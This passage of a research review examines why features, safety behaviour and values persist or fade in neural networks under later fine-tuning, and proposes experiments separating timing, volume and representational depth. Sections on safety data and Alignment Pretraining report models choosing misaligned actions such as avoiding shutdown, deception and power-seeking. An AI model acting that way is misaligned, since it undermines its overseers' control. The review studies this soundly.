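The models with a higher λ might have done better only because they had trained on more music in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a matched-budget test, in which each model trained on all the music data exactly once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining worsened the music loss after post-training but improved it after the chemistry phase. The amount of music data can't explain this, since it was the same for every model, and neither can recency, since the models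 that had trained on more of the music recently retained less.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the two extremes, but they also report that retention consistently improved as λ rose. These findings seem inconsistent unless "best" means the best balance between immediate performance and retention.

The benefit of early exposure was fairly general. Further experiments used instruction-following data in place of music or chemistry, and varied the settings of both later stages. Early exposure gave a better trade-off between keeping the old ability and learning the new one in all four combinations of datasets. In models with a billion weights, the trade-off improved for music and for a modern mixture of instructions, but not noticeably for FLAN, an older instruction dataset. Adding dropout during post-training improved retention further at both sizes. Replaying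 a little general text during post-training clearly helped only the smaller models retain the specialised ability.

### Features that later training leaves alone

To explain these results, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network with three kinds of feature. Invariant features have the same correct strength in every phase. Inconsistent features are active in every phase, but their correct strength is different on the specialised data than on the pretraining and customer data. Specialised features are active only on the specialised data.

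A linear network learns strong patterns first. If a specialised feature has strength β in the music data, and music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is αβ. With β = 10 and α = 0.03, that is 0.3, so the network learns the feature if it trains long enough to reach patterns that weak. Without early exposure to music, the effective strength is zero, and the network does not learn the feature in post-training either, because a feature at zero stays at zero. The network can then improve on music only by changing the inconsistent features, and chemistry training changes those back. A network that has learned the specialised features can store some of its knowledge of music in them, and chemistry inputs never activate them.

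Representational depth predicts that features last because later learning uses them, but the specialised features last because later training doesn't use them. Feng and colleagues' proof that the network with early exposure forgets no more than the other assumes, among other things, that the customer's data never activates the specialised features. They did not look for such features inside their language models, so early exposure might help real models in another way.

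They also fine-tuned the instruction-following version of OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion weights, on chemistry. This model forgot less on familiar examples, meaning those that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that it had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the others. All three explanations of durability could account for this, because familiar examples may resemble text that the model saw early or often, or may use general features on which much other learning depends.

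### Early, spread out or mixed with other data?

Mixing music into pretraining changes when the network trains on it, but also spreads that training over many more updates and surrounds it with other text, so the network has to learn about music while remaining good at everything else. Feng and colleagues didn't include a run with all the music in one early block, which would have tested early training on music without the mixing.

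Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, give evidence that mixing specialised text with general text matters in itself. They repeated 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs throughout 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuned on the same specialised text. When music made up 5% of the mixture, it was repeated about 33 times before fine-tuning, yet the model overfitted less during fine-tuning than one pretrained without the music. When models trained on the specialised text alone, loss on new specialised texts began to rise after roughly five passes. A model can therefore benefit from many more repetitions when they are mixed with general text.

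Models with early exposure ended with a loss 2.0% lower on music, 1.5% lower on proofs and 0.8% lower on chemistry. They also forgot less of the general text, which Baek and colleagues attribute to needing smaller changes during fine-tuning. When the specialised dataset was small, however, starting later worked better than starting at the beginning of pretraining, which suggests that too many repetitions can cancel the benefit of an early start.

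These comparisons did not equalise the models' total exposure to the specialised text. The ordinary model could repeat that text during fine-tuning for as long as it helped, but it did not get the dozens of extra passes during pretraining. The experiments also had no third phase of training on unrelated data. The results therefore show how well a model learns specialised material and how much general knowledge it keeps, but not whether the specialised ability would survive later fine-tuning by a customer.

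### When should safety data begin?

Developers can also introduce safety data during pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models trained this way kept their safety behaviour better through fine-tuning than models that learned it only in post-training. This result does not establish when in pretraining developers should introduce the data.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced safety data to models with 1.7 billion weights, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In one version, a special tag also marked harmful text. They introduced this material from the beginning, or after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and used only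 harmless text until then. A fourth model saw only harmless text for all of pretraining (100%).

They tested each model after pretraining, after ordinary instruction training that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. They generated text with standard sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards those most likely to produce the tag for harmful text. The table shows which starting points gave the safest results.

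| Test | Standard sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks using optimised text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper gives different values for the third row. The main text puts the best start under standard sampling at roughly 20%, a figure caption puts it at 0% or 20%, and the abstract gives a range from 20% to 60%. Whichever is right, the safest starting point depended on how the model generated its answers, and starting earlier was not always better.

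In this experiment, models that started receiving safety data earlier also received more of it. A model that started at 0% received it throughout the 600 billion tokens of training, while one that started at 60% received it only during the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must also matter because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This doesn't follow, because there could be a best amount of safety data, with both more and less giving worse results. Testing the effect of timing would require giving every model the same total amount of safety data and varying only when it starts.

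Sam and colleagues suggest that delaying safety training helps because the model first forms stable representations of language, which the training can then build on, making safety harder to remove. In this explanation, safety lasts because it depends on earlier features, whereas representational depth would make safety last if later features depended on it. Sam and colleagues did not test either possibility.

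### Pretraining on text about AI

Other pretraining data can influence safety behaviour even if it contains no refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories, articles and other documents about AI systems affect how a model trained on them behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents describing AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

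Each test question offered a choice between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
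| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about badly behaved AI became less misaligned than the unfiltered one, so post-training did not simply preserve the differences that pretraining had created.

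This is a fairly weak test of durability because post-training did little to counter what the model had learned earlier. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the model itself.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the good examples appeared. After identical post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in an extra phase covering the final 1% of training before post-training. The late version used about a tenth as many artificial tokens (500 million instead of 5.5 billion), so neither an early start nor a large volume seems to have been essential. It may matter more that the model learned from documents about AI before it learned to act as an assistant. The small difference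 between the two figures could be due to chance, because cost limited each condition to a single training run.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used a similar late phase, then trained the model on data that conflicted with it. Small amounts of this data could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one fairly simple setting and few repeated runs, but they are a more demanding test of durability than post-training on mostly unrelated examples.

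### Behaviour can fade long before the representation

Most of these studies measure durability by a model's behaviour, which can be misleading. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a reduced version of an artificial grammar. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted variants of each symbol but continued to represent them for far longer.

Luo and colleagues measured the representation by replacing a permitted variant in the context with a deleted one and checking whether the network's internal activity changed. They measured suppression by tracking how often the deleted variants appeared in the network's output. The grammar had four levels, from small groups of symbols up to whole sequences. Suppression took longer at higher levels, in proportion to m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of variants kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level. With three variants kept, suppression at level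 4 takes about five times as long as at level 1. The representations at different levels began to degrade at about the same time, long after suppression at every level.

Suppression and degradation also depended differently on the learning rate, η. The training algorithm makes every update about the same size. In t updates, a weight moves about ηt if the updates all push it in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because they partly cancel. Tripling the learning rate should therefore cut the time to move a given distance to a third if the updates are consistent, and to a ninth if they are random. Suppression of the behaviour followed the pattern for consistent updates, and degradation of the representation followed the pattern for random ones.

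Continued suppression could still have been damaging the representation. To check, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that a wrong token no longer affected training once its score was far enough below the highest score. The behaviour stopped declining, but the representation degraded on the same schedule as before. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the representation, and strong weight decay destroyed it sooner, but neither changed the initial suppression.

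The English–French model and an English–Turkish model both followed the same two stages, so the effect doesn't require closely related languages. The English–French model relearned French much less readily once its representations of the language had begun to degrade. The two stages were separate only in some cases in two larger models for writing computer code, which were fine-tuned to use particular formatting. These experiments mostly narrowed the range of the training data. Fine-tuning that opposes an old representation could destroy it faster.

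A behavioural test can underestimate how durable a learned behaviour is. Huang and colleagues found that a model that had lost its safety behaviour during fine-tuning regained it faster than it had first learned it. They found the same for the tone of a model's writing and for broad misbehaviour picked up from narrow training. A test that only counted safe answers after fine-tuning would not have detected what remained. Likewise, suppressing an unwanted behaviour doesn't show that the model has lost the ability behind it.

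A behavioural test run too early can also overestimate how durable a behaviour is. Feng and colleagues could not tell from the loss on music data after post-training which models would forget most. Measuring retention requires training the model further, and the result may depend on what it is trained on.

Behaviour does not always fade before the representations related to it. When Li and Sreedhar's models lost the pronoun rule on web text, the gender of the name also became hard to decode from their activity at the point where they had to choose the pronoun. In the safety experiments by Sam and colleagues, the best time to introduce safety data depended on whether representations or behaviour were measured. Introducing the data from the beginning of pretraining made safe and harmful text easiest to distinguish in the final layer, but models given the data later usually behaved more safely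 under standard sampling.

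## Could an experiment tell representational depth apart from timing and volume?

Ordinary training data can't separate the three explanations, because a pattern that appears earlier usually also gets more practice and is followed by more learning. Suppose a pattern appears 10 times per 1,000 updates in a training run of 100,000 updates. If it first appears at update 10,000, the network trains on 900 examples of it, and other features have 90,000 updates to develop on top of it. If it first appears at update 60,000, those figures fall to 400 examples and 40,000 updates. Raising the late pattern's rate to 22.5 examples per 1,000 updates would equalise the number of examples, but not the time left for other features to build on it.

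Reordering a collection of natural text doesn't solve the problem. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, after sorting it by measures of linguistic difficulty. Sorting also changed when each kind of source appeared in training, so the experiments could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. A decisive experiment has to set timing, volume and depth independently, which is easiest with artificial data.

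### One feature, eight histories

Suppose each input is a list of 30 values, each +1 or −1. The target feature, A, is the product x₁x₂. "Lessons" are examples where the correct output is A itself. In later tasks, the correct output is A multiplied by one more input, such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁x₂x₄. As with the staircase functions, these tasks are far easier for a network that already represents A.

The experimenters give the network 2,000 or 20,000 lessons, in either an early or a late slot. The network then learns eight later tasks. In half of the conditions, all eight need A, and in the rest they all need a different feature instead, B = x₅x₆, which the network learned in the same way. Every network therefore has the same amount to learn after the lessons. The later tasks occupy the same stretch of training in every run, after both lesson slots, so early lessons don't give the network more time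 to build on A. The experimenters should check that A is still usable when the later tasks begin, since otherwise those tasks can't build on it.

Finally, every network trains on the same unrelated data. In these data, x₁ and x₂ should vary, but the labels should depend only on other inputs. If the data never activated A, its weights would barely change and A would persist in every condition. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts for A.

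| Start | Lessons | Later tasks that need A | Timing | Volume | Representational depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Few | None | Lasts | Fades | Fades |
| Early | Few | Eight | Lasts | Fades | Lasts |
| Early | Many | None | Lasts | Lasts | Fades |
| Early | Many | Eight | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |
| Late | Few | None | Fades | Fades | Fades |
| Late | Few | Eight | Fades | Fades | Lasts |
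| Late | Many | None | Fades | Lasts | Fades |
| Late | Many | Eight | Fades | Lasts | Lasts |

More than one explanation may be right, and the effect of one factor may depend on the others. Suppose an early start improves retention by 20 points when no later task depends on A, but by only 5 points when eight do. The average effect, 12.5 points, describes neither case. Something like this happened in Zevin and Seidenberg's word simulations, where the early advantage disappeared once late words could reuse what the network had learned from early ones. Depth may also matter only after many lessons, if a few lessons leave A too weak for later tasks to use. The analysis should therefore report the effect of each factor at both levels of the others.

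The results may also depend on the network's size and prior training. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that smaller models favour what they learned early over later data more strongly than larger ones do. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) argues that the order of data matters a great deal for networks trained from scratch but much less for pretrained ones. Experiments on small networks trained from scratch could therefore overestimate the effect of timing in large pretrained ones.

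### Measuring what is left

Behaviour, representation and relearning speed need separate tests. In the two-weight example, a later output preserved the old feature but made the old answer fade faster. The table's predictions for depth therefore apply to the representation of A and to how quickly the network relearns A, but not necessarily to the network's answers immediately after fine-tuning.

A network can give a wrong answer because it has lost a feature or because its output layer no longer uses that feature correctly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. Adjusting the output connections restores performance if the feature is still distinct from the others, but no later layer can fully recover a feature that has faded or come to overlap with others. They trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn,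 then rebuilt the output layer for each pair to fit the changed features. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so fading was probably the main cause of forgetting.

Relearning speed should be compared with the learning speed of a control network, because long training can make a network slower to learn anything. *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10, then on an oversimplified version of it, then on CIFAR-10 again. The network relearned CIFAR-10 more slowly than a new network learned it. The control should therefore have the same training history, except for the earlier training on the task being relearned. For example, if a network relearns task A in 900 updates and the control needs 1,200, the earlier training on A reduced the updates needed by 300. Comparing the network only with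 a new one that learns A in 700 updates would miss this benefit.

A network may also forget less because it learned less of the new data. Experimenters can control for this by varying the learning rate of the final phase and comparing networks that do equally well on the new data, as Feng and colleagues did.

### Later tasks are also practice

Every example of x₁x₂x₃ uses A. If the eight later tasks have 5,000 examples each, they add 40,000 uses. A network with few lessons and eight dependent tasks then uses A 42,000 times, more than twice as often as a network with many lessons and no dependent tasks (20,000). If A lasted longer in the first network, either volume or depth could explain the difference.

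Later tasks can work as practice for earlier ones. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), a network's error on an old task kept falling after training switched to a new task that shared components with the old one. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network forgot a task more slowly the more times it had trained on it.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, show how sharing alone could make a feature durable. In their linear model, each update strengthens whatever the data support, after which all weights shrink by a fraction d. The fraction of a direction's full strength that survives in the long run is

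f = (1 − d)ηλ / (d + (1 − d)ηλ),

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how much the data support that direction. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.001, a direction with λ = 0.01 keeps 50% of its strength. If four equally common patterns share the direction, λ rises to 0.04 and it keeps 80%. Nothing in this model is computed from anything else, so the extra durability comes entirely from practice.

The experimenters can fix this by counting every use of A and adding a third group of networks that use A without building on it. During the later stretch of training, these networks answer the original question about A another 40,000 times, in place of an equal amount of filler. If the eight dependent tasks have an advantage over this repetition, the number of uses can't explain it. The size of the weight updates still could, because a network makes little error on a question it has mastered, so its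 updates are small. The experimenters should therefore record the total change that each kind of example makes to the weights carrying A, and compare networks in which these totals are similar.

Even with a perfect match, there would be a more basic problem because gradient descent keeps no record of what depends on A. It corrects damage to A only while changing A still produces an error on the training data. In the two-weight example, the later output protected the feature because training on that output continued. If the final phase includes none of the tasks that depend on A, earlier training on them can help protect A only through its lasting effects on the weights, such as a stronger A or several copies of it.

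The experiment would therefore benefit from two versions of the final phase, one with only unrelated data and one that also includes the dependent tasks but no lessons on A. If the dependent tasks protect A only in the mixed version, the protection comes from continued indirect practice, and representational depth is arguably a special case of volume. If they protect A in both versions, and by more than plain repetition does, building on the feature must have made a lasting change to the network.

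### Recency, learning rates and neighbouring data

Examples practiced late are more recent when testing begins, which could hide a real advantage of early learning. Gao and colleagues trained a small network on the same 153,600 examples in different orders, so that extra practice on selected items came early, was spread evenly or came late. With fairly strong weight decay, the network's average probability for the right answer on those items was 0.42 with early practice, 0.64 with even practice and 0.72 with late practice. For the other items, it fell from 0.51 with early practice to 0.14 with late practice. Without weight decay, the gap between late and early practice on the selected items was only 0.02.

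Experimenters can reduce the effect of recency by ending every schedule with the same short refresher. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught small networks a rule with exceptions, keeping total exposure to each item equal. Networks that saw the exceptions mostly early did worse on them at the end than networks trained in mixed order, and networks that saw them mostly late did better. When the researchers added an identical mixed block to the end of every schedule, the disadvantage of seeing exceptions early vanished. The advantage of seeing them late only shrank, from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, so recency can't fully explain it.

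Measures of the representation need the same precaution. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn and found a direction in its activations that reflected their order. Retraining on an old dataset moved that dataset towards the recent end, so its position mainly depended on when the model had last seen it. Traces of the order persisted through later training on mixed data, so a short refresher may not remove them completely.

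Most training schedules also lower the learning rate over time, so later examples produce smaller updates. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* describes earlier work on a model with 1.5 billion weights, in which ordered data beat shuffled data at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank under a standard declining one. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated data to the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually throughout.

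The main experiment should therefore use a constant learning rate, with a second version that lowers it. But a constant rate doesn't make all points in training equivalent. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each training example moved a Pythia model towards its final weights. The average peaked around update 40,000 of 143,000 and had no simple relation to the learning rate. By the end, 8–10% of examples were moving the model away from its final weights. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of training and found that, under some schedules, the best place was well before the end. An experiment that introduced A only early or late could miss such a peak, so it would be better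 to introduce A at five or six different points.

The rest of the data has to stay in place too, so the lessons on A should only trade slots with filler. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted invented strings in a language model's fine-tuning data and measured how well the model memorized them. The median memorization score for one group of strings was 1.91 when no other planted strings were present and 7.21 when a second group had appeared repeatedly before it, even though the first group's positions and number of repetitions were the same in both cases.

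### How many networks?

Yang and Park found that networks differing only in their random seed can fine-tune very differently, so one run per condition would show very little. Suppose retention varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of a single factor at the usual 5% significance level, experimenters would need about 126 runs, or 16 per condition. They would need about 500 runs, or 63 per condition, to detect an interaction of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. This is feasible for very small networks. At seven minutes per run, as in the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, 500 runs would take about 58 hours on a laptop.

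Comparing A with B inside the same network can get more from each run. Both features have identical lessons, and the experimenters choose at random which one the later tasks build on. Subtracting one feature's retention from the other's removes any seed effect common to both. However, the two features share the network's capacity, so protecting one might harm the other, and some runs should teach only one of them.

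### What a measure of depth must show

In this experiment, the researchers set depth by choosing the later tasks. They still need to measure it, both to check that those tasks really used A and to apply the results to models trained on ordinary data. One suitable measure adds up learning dependence over the later tasks:

D = sum of (1 − n_with / n_without).

Here n_with is the number of updates a task takes after lessons on A, and n_without is the number it takes after equally long lessons on an irrelevant feature. A task that takes 1,000 updates with A and 1,100 without it adds 0.09. If the same task takes 10,000 updates without A, it adds 0.90, and if the network can't learn it at all without A, it adds 1.

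D does not depend on what happens during the final fine-tuning. If depth were defined as resistance to change, the claim that deep features last would be true by definition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define the "belief depth" of a fact implanted in a language model partly by whether the model maintains it under challenge. This is reasonable for judging how well editing methods work, but such a score could not explain why a belief is robust. Their challenges are arguments and instructions to reconsider rather than further training, so the overlap with durability is only partial. The same problem would arise with the 51 Pythia features that Stecher and colleagues selected for their stability. Finding many features downstream of these 51 could not explain their stability unless less stable features were analyzed in the same way.

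A measure also has to give similar results across seeds. If D for the same set of features correlates at only 0.5 between independently trained networks, even a perfect underlying relation with durability would show up as a correlation of at most about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Different methods, such as withholding the lessons on A and deleting A just before the later tasks begin, should also rank features in roughly the same order, although deletion may damage other features.

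An experiment should also check that an effect passes through the representation. Rubruck and colleagues found that a simple-to-complex order improved networks' learning of exceptions by 5.1 points after pretraining on a one-feature rule, but by only 1.8 points after pretraining on a two-feature rule. When they froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that only the output weights could carry earlier learning forward, the order helped almost equally in both cases (11.1 and 11.3 points). The difference therefore depended on how pretraining had changed the hidden representation.

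A measure of depth should not score a feature higher just because its signal is stronger. The networks studied by Lampinen and colleagues provide a useful test, because the features all have the same role and none depends on another. A valid measure should give the easy, strong feature and the hard, weak one the same score, close to zero. Part of the apparent difference in strength came from how the researchers first measured it. When they trained the hard feature first and counted every combination of the inputs it depends on, the gap disappeared. But if a network learned a later task faster because A was strong, D should count that speedup.

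The last requirement is that adding D to timing and volume improves predictions of durability. Researchers could fit one statistical model using timing and volume and another that also uses D, then compare their predictions on networks and features not used for fitting. The comparison needs new data because adding any variable tends to improve the fit to the original data.

### The closest existing experiments

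No published experiment seems to vary depth, timing and volume independently. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closest to varying depth. Park trained transformers on one, two, three or seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 cities, using the same kind of data as in the later experiments with Yang. Models trained on a single task formed quite different maps of the cities, while those trained on two or three tasks formed much more similar ones, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers even when the models had no task in common. The maps of models trained on two or three tasks also varied less between seeds.

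The models couldn't learn to decide whether two line segments cross when they trained on that task alone, but they could when they trained on any other task alongside it. Park suggests that the other task supplied a map that the models could use for the crossing task. If so, learning the crossing task depended strongly on that map, but the models learned both tasks at the same time, so the experiment doesn't establish which representation came first.

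Park also taught the seven-task model about 100 invented cities. The fine-tuning data included some of the original data to prevent forgetting, so the experiment could not test whether a map lasts longer when more tasks rely on it. When the new data included the distance task, the model failed to place the new cities on its existing map, and a simple decoder's errors in locating them were nearly ten times as large as when the data came only from other tasks. The distance task could have used the shared map, but training seems to have stored the new cities elsewhere. A measure like D is therefore necessary, because knowing that a task could use a feature is not enough to count the task as a dependent.

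The toy model by Masip and colleagues suggests one way that more later tasks could make a feature less durable. Several outputs read from one layer, and training on a new task pushes each active feature along the directions that those outputs read. In a layer with 20 dimensions, 5 outputs leave at least 15 dimensions where training does not push the feature, but 15 outputs may leave only 5. In their simulations, adding outputs increased forgetting when later tasks activated old features without needing them. An experiment on depth must therefore distinguish later tasks that need A from those that only activate it.

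*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) also comes close, using artificial sequences of tasks that share features in different repeating patterns. But a feature that returns in more tasks is also trained more, so these patterns don't separate volume from the number of tasks that use the feature.

### When the target is a value

Replacing A with a value, such as putting honesty before politeness, makes the experiment much harder. Many questions about values have no single correct answer, so accuracy can't measure retention. *Value Drifts* (2025) instead compares the distribution of a model's stances. Suppose a model supports a position in 70% of its answers, is neutral in 20% and opposes it in 10%, and after fine-tuning the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 20 percentage points, which is the smallest share of answers that must have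 changed stance. This measures how much the model's stances changed, but not whether the value itself changed or only how the model expresses it.

*Value Drifts* also shows that a value can look durable because later training barely opposes it. Models acquired values from example answers and kept them through later preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, so preference training put little pressure on the earlier ones. When the researchers widened the difference, preference training could override the earlier values. An experiment on durability should therefore include several strengths of opposing training.

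A model may also stop expressing a value without losing it, so relearning tests matter even more here. Results can also depend on the setting. Slocum and colleagues trained models to believe a false law of gravity, and one of them used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A test of values should likewise include direct questions, practical choices and tasks in which the value matters only indirectly.

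The hardest part of the experiment may be deciding which later learning builds on a value. Researchers could teach a model a general principle and then rules for eight areas, such as medicine or journalism, that follow from it. The control group would learn equally complex rules that follow from a different principle. If the principle reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn the rules, later learning depends on it. But each rule is also an example of the principle, so learning the rules gives the model practice with the principle, and the experiment must control for that repetition.

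Familiar values are also unsuitable for the conditions with a late start or few lessons, because ordinary pretraining text discusses them from the beginning. Sam and colleagues could delay their safety data, but not the other text about harm that their models were trained on. Using an invented principle, such as always giving priority to the older of two requests, would let experimenters control timing and volume. But a model would probably have far less other knowledge connected to that principle than to honesty, and if depth matters, this could itself make the principle less durable.
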